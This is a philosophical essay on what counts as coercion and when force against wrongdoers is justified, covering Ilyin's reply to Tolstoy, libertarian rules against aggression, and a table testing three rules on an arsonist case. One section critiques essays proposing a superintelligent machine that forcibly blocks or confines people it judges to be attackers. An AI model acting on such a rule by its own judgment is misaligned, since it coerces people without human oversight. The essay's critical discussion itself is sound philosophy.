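The Russian philosopher Ivan Ilyin answered Tolstoy in *On Resistance to Evil by Force* (1925), which he wrote in exile after the Bolsheviks won the civil war. He dedicated it to the soldiers and leaders of the defeated White Army, according to ROCOR Studies (2016), a site on the history of the Russian Orthodox Church Outside Russia. Some émigrés blamed Tolstoy for the defeat. Nikolai Berdyaev, another Russian philosopher, had written in 1918 that the revolution was a triumph of Tolstoyism.

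Ilyin thought that Tolstoy had gone wrong by calling every use of force violence. Krasucka (2025), in *Ivan Ilyin on Resistance to Evil by Force*, sets out the terms he wanted to use instead. Several of them are hard to translate, because Russian has more words for compelling people than English does:

- *Zastavlenie*, the general term, means imposing one's will on someone without waiting for him to see the point and agree. A person can also do this to himself.
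- When one person does it to another, it can take the form of psychological compulsion, physical compulsion or *presechenie*, which literally means "cutting" and refers to cutting an evil act short.
- *Nasilie*, "violence", is a term of condemnation. Ilyin reserved it for reprehensible cases, in which the will behind the act is malicious or its aim is evil.

Under this classification, the woman who locks the gate cuts short an evil act without committing violence. Because she imposes her will on the arsonist, Ilyin would agree with Anderson that locking the gate belongs in the same category as threats.

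Ilyin separated the terms because "violence" already implies that the act is wrong, so anyone arguing that violence is sometimes permissible would seem to be arguing that the impermissible is permissible. This is a good reason to want a neutral word, but changing the word does not answer Tolstoy, who could adopt Ilyin's vocabulary and still say that nobody may stop an act by force.

Ilyin therefore needed an argument about what force can do. He agreed with Tolstoy that force cannot make a bad man good. But as Evlampiev and Yue explain, he thought each person's soul is enclosed in his body and cut off from other souls. In his view, purely spiritual methods may therefore never reach the villain, so other people have to act on him through his body.

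Ilyin still wanted them to try gentler methods first. Filosofia Esoterica's *Il'in and Tolstoy on the Use of Force* reproduces a passage by the philosopher Nikolai Lossky that summarizes this requirement and quotes Ilyin's examples. Ilyin wrote that it is right to push an absent-minded walker back from a precipice, to snatch poison from a man about to kill himself, to strike an assassin's hand as he aims, and "to knock down an incendiary in the nick of time". His last example is an armed attack on a crowd of soldiers who are raping a child.

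Ballou could have accepted most of the list, as long as nobody broke the assassin's wrist, but he would have had to reject the last example. When the rescuers shoot the soldiers, they end the rape and everything else the soldiers would ever have done. Calling this "cutting an act short" is misleadingly mild, even if the rescuers are right to shoot.

Ilyin thought physical force was justified only if five conditions were met. A genuinely evil will must have shown itself in an outward act, so he would not have let the woman seize a man merely for having wicked thoughts. She must also recognize the evil correctly and have an authentic love of the good. Nobody else can check whether her love is authentic, and a fanatic would be sure that his was.

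Ilyin's critics attacked him on this point. Krasucka thinks the ferocity of the response surprised him, since other Russian philosophers had already criticized Tolstoy. Berdyaev was among those who replied, as S. A. Nizhnikov reports in *О допустимости силы* ("On the Permissibility of Force"). Berdyaev was no Tolstoyan, but he wrote that a secret police acting in God's name would be more repulsive than one acting in the devil's. He thought Ilyin was encouraging people to identify themselves with good and their enemies with evil.

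Berdyaev's objection is about the sort of people who would use Ilyin's argument, and it doesn't show that anyone should let the assassin shoot. Ilyin also partly answered it by holding that war is sometimes necessary but never just, and that those who fight share responsibility for the situation that made fighting necessary. Someone who remembered this would be less likely to feel like an agent of God, but it would restrain only people already inclined to doubt themselves.

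Evlampiev and Yue conclude that Tolstoy and Ilyin were each right, given their different ideas about how souls are related. A person who doesn't know which idea is true still has to decide what to do about the arsonist. The Russian ethicist R. G. Apresyan avoids the metaphysics and argues that the duty to oppose evil takes priority over the duty not to use force. In his view, nobody should use force first, but people must use it against violence when other methods fail. He adds that they then need further rules that limit what they do and hold them responsible for using more force than the situation required.

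### Rules against aggression

Libertarians also forbid people to use force first, and many of them state this as a rule against coercion. The British liberal Auberon Herbert did not want to forbid every kind of pressure. In an 1885 essay quoted in Richman's *TGIF*, he distinguished "direct" from "indirect" force. If I tie a man's hands and empty his pockets, I use direct force, because I act whether or not he consents. Herbert said the same of a law that keeps a man out of public houses, so his term covers legal commands as well as physical restraint. An employer who offers a job on harsh terms uses only indirect force, because the arrangement needs the worker's consent. Herbert thought the world could get rid of direct compulsion but never of indirect compulsion. Richman accepts the distinction but regrets the name "indirect force" because it makes bargaining sound like a milder form of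 assault.

Consent cannot be the only test when someone attacks, because the arsonist does not consent when the woman grabs him, just as the man with the empty pockets did not. Richman adds natural rights to the test. He describes an aggressor as someone who makes his victim do what the victim has a natural right not to do, or stops the victim from doing what he has a natural right to do. Nobody has a natural right to burn down an occupied house, so by this definition the woman is not an aggressor when she stops the arsonist.

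Once the rule is about rights, "coercion" may be the wrong name for what it forbids. Kinsella (2009), in *The Problem with "Coercion"*, criticizes his fellow libertarians for using the word as a synonym for "aggression", which means starting the use of force. He argues that the two overlap but are not the same. Threatening to hurt an escaped aggressor unless he returns to his cell is coercion but not aggression. Murder is aggression, but it is not coercion if the killer doesn't use a threat to make the victim do something.

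Kinsella's murder example assumes that coercion requires a threat. The day before he gave it, he had defined coercion as using force to make someone do something, which might include dragging that person. But his rule forbids aggression, so it does not depend on whether coercion requires a threat. The captor who chains a sleeping man to a wall breaks the rule because he has started the use of force, even if he has coerced no one. The woman who pins the arsonist's arms does not break it. By giving up the word "coercion", Kinsella avoids choosing between the pressure account and the enforcement account.

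Daniel McCarthy, another libertarian, replied that "coercion" is not as neutral as Kinsella had claimed. One dictionary defines coercing as restraining or dominating by force, and McCarthy thought libertarians should not want to dominate anyone, even people they may restrain. He also pointed out that the Latin *coercitio* meant a Roman magistrate's power to punish people summarily to make them obey. Kinsella conceded that the word has mostly negative connotations but still thought it a misleading name for aggression.

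Kinsella is right that a libertarian who says he opposes all coercion commits himself to too much. Kinsella's own rule has a different weakness, which is that, like Rothbard's definition of coercion, it cannot be applied until we know who owns what. Putting up a fence, for example, may be aggression or a defence against it, depending on who owns the land.

### An artificial guardian

A recent proposal applies a rule of this kind to artificial intelligence. *The Agency Protection Principle*, a July 2025 essay in an online series on "Axionic" ethics, proposes replacing the libertarian rule against aggression with one about agency. It criticizes the older rule because libertarians cannot agree about what counts as aggression and because they take property rights for granted. It also argues that the rule is circular, since coercion is justified only as a response to aggression, and aggression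 turns out to mean illegitimate coercion. This last charge is unfair to Kinsella, who defines aggression as starting the use of force. Under the essay's own rule, coercion is justified if and only if it prevents or remedies violations of someone's voluntary agency.

*The Non-Harm Invariant* (December 2025) describes how a superintelligent machine would follow such a rule. The essay defines harm as "the non-consensual collapse of another agent's option-space". The machine may rescue people, for example by correcting an accident or misinformation that has disrupted their plans, but it may not override them by replacing those plans, even for their own good. If one person, A, tries to release a pathogen designed to kill another, the machine blocks him. The essay argues that "Stopping A is not overriding A" because a person who tries to destroy someone else's agency is not exercising his own.

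The July essay describes stopping an attacker as justified coercion, as Kant does. The December essay says it is not even an override, which is close to Cheyney Ryan's view that a woman who fights off a rapist does not coerce him. The later description is less plausible, because the man with the pathogen has a plan, however wicked, and the machine stops him from carrying it out. The December essay could have called this an override and still permitted the machine to stop him.

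The exemption also covers less than it seems to. It might cover locking a laboratory door. But if the machine shut the man in a cell, it would also stop him from reading his mail and seeing his friends, neither of which destroys anyone's agency. By the essay's definition, the cell would harm him. The essay doesn't address how much the machine may do to an attacker beyond blocking the attack.

These essays are one author's proposal. They include no experiments and leave much of the work unfinished. For example, the July essay's summary lists how to measure a loss of agency as an open question. The December essay claims that a machine able to reflect on itself could not coherently break the rule, because denying other agents' agency would undermine its own. This is unconvincing, since a burglar can understand what an agent is and value his own freedom while caring nothing for his victim's.

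### What the word is for

Kinsella wanted a different word for a particular purpose. The legal theorist Mitchell Berman concludes more generally that the right concept of coercion depends on what someone is trying to establish by using it. People make claims about coercion for at least two purposes: to show that the coercer acted wrongly, or to show that the person coerced should escape the usual consequences of what he did, such as blame or a binding contract.

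Suppose the woman points her gun at the arsonist and tells him to get rid of his petrol. He throws it into a stream, where it poisons a farmer's sheep. If the farmer blames him, the arsonist can reasonably answer that he was coerced, because he had no acceptable alternative. But his complaint that the woman coerced him does not show that she did anything wrong. He uses "coerced" first to excuse himself and then to accuse her, and the facts that matter to one use may not matter to the other.

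The pressure account is useful for questions about excuses, because it separates someone who gave in to a threat from someone who could not act at all. It is much less useful for deciding what the woman may do, since her grip may need a justification too.

The word "coercion" has a third use, in rules of conduct. The woman has to apply the rule before she acts, without knowing how a court would judge her or the attacker, so a concept that works well for a judge reviewing a contract may be useless to her.

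The philosopher Matt Zwolinski doubts that calling an act coercive does much to show that it is wrong, even when no one is being attacked. Anderson quotes his argument in *Coercion in Employment*. If an act counts as coercive only when it is wrong, then it is circular to call the act wrong because it is coercive, as rights-based theorists do. If "coercive" is a neutral description, it applies equally to an employer who insists that his staff arrive on time and one who insists that they sleep with him, so we can't use it to tell which of them is acting wrongly.

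The same dilemma applies to the woman's oath. If coercion is wrong by definition, she has sworn not to violate people's rights in a certain way, but she cannot learn from the oath what those rights are. If "coerce" is morally neutral, she has sworn not to do some things she ought to do.

Anderson replies by narrowing the neutral description, so that someone with superior power coerces only if he uses it "at-will", for purposes he chooses himself. An employer who demands that his staff turn up is forced to do so because he has to serve customers, while an employer who demands sex is acting on his own arbitrary will. Anderson can therefore distinguish the two employers without first deciding who has which rights.

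This argument works better for employers than for defenders. If the woman has no other way to save the family, necessity seems to dictate that she hold the arsonist, much as the market dictates punctuality. By this reasoning she does not coerce him, yet Anderson says elsewhere that a woman who stops a rapist by threatening to kill him does coerce him, with justification. He could answer that an emergency gives her a good reason to act but leaves the decision to her. But the same would then be true of the employer, who is free to close his business.

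### Three versions of the rule

Someone who wants to forbid coercion can avoid some of these difficulties by leaving out the word and writing down what people may not do. There are three obvious ways to do it:

- *The threat rule*: do not threaten anyone.
- *The force rule*: do not threaten anyone or use force on anyone.
- *The rights rule*: do not threaten or use force on anyone who is acting within his rights.

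A supporter of the pressure account might choose the threat rule. Tolstoy's principle is close to the force rule, and Kinsella's is close to the rights rule. The table applies all three rules to the woman's five methods and to the captor who chains up a sleeping man.

| Act | Threat rule | Force rule | Rights rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman threatens to shoot the arsonist | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, if nothing less would save the family |
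| She locks the gate | Allowed | Forbidden, if barriers are force | Allowed |
| She pins his arms | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| She sedates him | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, if nothing milder would work |
| She puts him in a cell for a week | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed only while he is dangerous |
| A captor silently chains a sleeping man to a wall | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

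The threat rule fails because it permits silent imprisonment. It also discourages warnings. Under the rule, the woman may not shout "Go home or I'll call the police", but she may call them silently and have the man taken away. If he would have gone home when he heard her shout, the rule leaves him worse off without helping the family.

The force rule protects the sleeping man, but it may forbid the woman from locking a gate. If closing off a space is a use of force, then bolting one's own front door against a burglar is too. The rule might even forbid standing between a killer and his victim, which Ballou thought noble, since a person in a narrow doorway closes it off as effectively as a plank does.

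The natural fix is to define force as acting on someone's body. The rule would then allow the gate, but it would also allow imprisoning someone without touching him, unless it separately forbade shutting people in. For example, a captor who quietly bolts the door while a man is asleep in his study has not touched him, but could keep him there until he starved.

Adding that clause would help in most cases, although a person can also be shut in from outside, as when every path from his house leads to someone else's locked gate. A more flexible rule would depend on how much a barrier closes off, for how long, and what its owner can then demand. But applying it would take judgement, and the force rule was attractive mainly because it was simple. Even a revised force rule would forbid her to seize the man's arms if he climbed over the gate.

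The rights rule gives the most acceptable results in the table, but only because the table adds conditions that the rule does not contain. Read literally, the rule offers no protection to someone acting outside his rights, even if he is only pushing into a queue. It needs further rules of the kind Apresyan asks for, which limit force to what is necessary and proportionate. Those limits have to be reapplied as the situation changes, since the arsonist may have given up his plan by his third day in the cell.

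The rights rule also requires someone to decide who the aggressor is. To apply the threat rule or the force rule, the woman needs to know only what she is doing, which she usually does. To apply the rights rule, she needs to know what the other person is entitled to do, and she may be wrong about that, as she was about the neighbour's brother. Ilyin's requirement that she recognize evil correctly does not give her a way to do so. People in a feud generally agree that only the aggressor should be restrained, but each side believes the other is the aggressor.

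A community can give the decision to police and courts, but they may arrive after the fire. Until then, the best the woman can do is prefer methods she can undo if she has misjudged the man, such as a gate or a brief hold, to a drug or a bullet. A mistake would then do less harm, but she still wouldn't know whether she was making one. Suppose she finds two men in the lane fighting over a can of petrol, each shouting that the other means to burn the house. The force rule forbids her to touch either of them, and the threat rule would let her lock up both. The rights rule lets her hold only the man who means to burn the house, but she has to choose before she can find out which man that is.
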